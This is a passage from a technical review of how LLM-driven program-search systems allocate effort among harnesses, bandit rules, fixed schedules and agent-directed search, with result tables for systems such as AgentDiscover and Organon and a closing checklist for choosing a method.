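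### Moving effort between whole search methods

A larger test treats entire search methods as the options. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared 30 sets of search rules, or harnesses, on 12 combinations of model and problem. They used more than 3.1 million model outputs and gave each harness the same number of outputs per run. The baseline was greedy search.

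No fixed harness was reliably better than greedy search. The best one added a 20% chance of changing a random earlier program. Its lead had a p-value of 0.023 on its own, but 0.678 after correcting for the number of harnesses tested. Reporting the best of many bandit settings requires the same correction.

Gupta and colleagues then tested adaptive allocation with a budget equal to five full runs. Their best schedule starts 12 runs with randomly chosen harnesses and keeps five after a quarter of a run, two after half and one after three quarters. The control completes all five runs it starts, using harnesses from the same pool.

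| Use of the budget | Mean score |
|---|---|
| One random harness, five runs | 82.49% |
| Five random harnesses, one run each | 84.54% |
| Greedy search, five runs | 84.35% |
| Dropping the weaker runs at three checkpoints | 85.75% |

The 1.2-point lead over the control comes from starting more runs and using early scores to drop the weak ones. All the schedules that kept one or two final runs beat the control, so the lead does not depend on one lucky schedule. But the scores come from resampling recorded runs, and most harnesses have only five. About 70% of the lead comes from one problem, the Heilbronn triangle.

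The timing of the first cut matters. After 10% of a run, the rank correlation between current and final scores ranged from 0 to 0.47 across the 12 combinations. By halfway, it exceeded 0.70 in 11 of them. Part of this rise is automatic, since the best score at halfway is also a candidate for the final best.

### The challenge from simple baselines

Gideoni and colleagues question whether elaborate control helps. Besides sequential conditioned sampling, they tested independent sampling, which generates many separate programs from the model and keeps the best, with no evolution. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and both simple methods beat it on eight of ten programming-contest problems.

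The mathematical tests have two weaknesses. Each problem had only one ShinkaEvolve run, because the three methods together cost more than $70 per problem. Also, both baselines used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve divided its calls among Pro and two cheaper models. The result is a reason for caution about the complete system, but it doesn't show how much was due to the bandit and how much to the weaker models in its pool.

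Later work supports both sides. Gupta and colleagues used many more runs and reached a similar conclusion about fixed harnesses, and Huang and colleagues found that strong example code can matter more than an elaborate search. Gideoni and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a very simple loop competed with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs, with experiments costing hundreds of dollars each. On the other side, ExpEvolve beat sequential conditioned sampling on most of its tasks, and Gupta and colleagues cite work by Tanveer in which a redesigned search needed far fewer samples than OpenEvolve.

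The choice of test problems limits any comparison of methods. On two of the nine problems, all three methods reached the same bound, so no selection rule could have improved the final score there. One was the uncertainty inequality, where every method reached 0.3521 (lower is better). When the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. Reformulating a task can therefore gain more than changing the selection rule, so a designer has reason to check for a better formulation before building an allocator.

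### Letting an agent direct the search

A third option is to give the decision to the language model itself. In *AgentDiscover*, a coding agent reads a database of earlier attempts, runs its own experiments and decides what to submit. It can apply a bandit rule by querying the database, or ignore such rules altogether. One task was to reduce the number of processor cycles that a program needs. The table shows the best result at equal spending on the same model, Claude Opus 5:

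| Spending | AgentDiscover | EvoX | CORAL | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 1,016 | 1,225 | 1,257 | 1,248 | 1,344 |
| $50 | 976 | 1,153 | 1,214 | 1,213 | 1,218 |
| $100 | 960 | 1,098 | 1,148 | 1,174 | 1,187 |

AgentDiscover's lead is large, although each entry comes from a single run. CORAL also lets agents direct the search, but it did worse than EvoX at every level of spending, so giving an agent control is evidently not enough by itself. AgentDiscover's agent can also test code before submitting it, while a model in an ordinary loop only proposes code.

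The ablations test fresh starts for the agent, several agents in parallel and advice from a second agent. The advice helped, with the advised copy finishing higher in ten of 15 pairs of copied runs, level in two and lower in three. No ablation keeps the agent's tools but replaces its choices with a fixed rule, so the benefit of having the agent make those choices remains unmeasured.

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting an agent rewrite the search rules during the run. The paper compares this method with OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX on 21 tasks, with a limit of 100 candidates, almost all written by the same model. The agents that wrote candidates could not run code, which makes the comparison more closely matched than AgentDiscover's. Organon scored highest on all ten programming-contest tasks, with a mean 20.5% above EvoX's, and on three of four tasks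 that involved speeding up graphics-processor code. On circle packing, it scored 2.6353, below ShinkaEvolve and EvoX, which both scored 2.6360.

The budget counts candidates but not the tokens that the main agent uses to study results and rewrite rules. Ahmed and colleagues did one run per task and no controlled ablation, and leave measuring the effect of individual changes to future work.

In Organon's records, there is evidence that agents can arrive at bandit-like rules themselves. On one contest task, combining programs gained an average of 4.3 points over the parent, compared with 0.5 for other operators, so the agent raised the share of combinations from one third to two thirds. On another task, the agent chose among types of change with probabilities based on their measured gains, which is in effect a bandit.

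Agents also make mistakes that a tested rule would avoid. In one run, Organon's agent wrote a survival rule backwards and kept the five worst candidates until it noticed the error. Ahmed and colleagues report that the agent in charge of another system, SwarmResearch, kept favouring the leading branches even after its developers changed the prompts to correct this.

The missing test would hold the agent, tools and budget constant, and compare interventions chosen by the agent with those chosen by a bandit and by a fixed rotation.

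### Choosing between a bandit and a fixed schedule

A few uniform runs provide most of the information needed to choose between a bandit and a fixed schedule. Five runs of 200 trials with ten arms give about 100 trials per arm, and comparing the first and second halves of the runs shows whether the arms' rewards drift. A few more runs with only the most promising arm show how much a bandit could improve on the uniform schedule. If the possible improvement is almost zero, the choice makes little difference, whatever the other results are.

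The thresholds in this checklist come from the arithmetic of noisy averages, so they are starting points:

| Question | Use a bandit if | Use a fixed schedule if |
|---|---|---|
| How much room is left to improve? | The best arm alone clearly beats uniform choice | Uniform runs already reach the best known score, or no single arm beats the mixture |
| How large are the gaps between arms? | Mean rewards differ by about one standard deviation or more | They differ by less than half of one, or only in rare successes |
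| How many trials does each arm get in an even split? | 20 or more, after merging similar arms | Fewer than ten |
| Does the best arm change? | It stays the same for most of the run, or changes at times that differ between runs | It changes at the same stage in every run, so the designer can set the phases by hand |
| How large are the batches? | The bandit can revise its choices at least ten times | The run consists of a few large batches |
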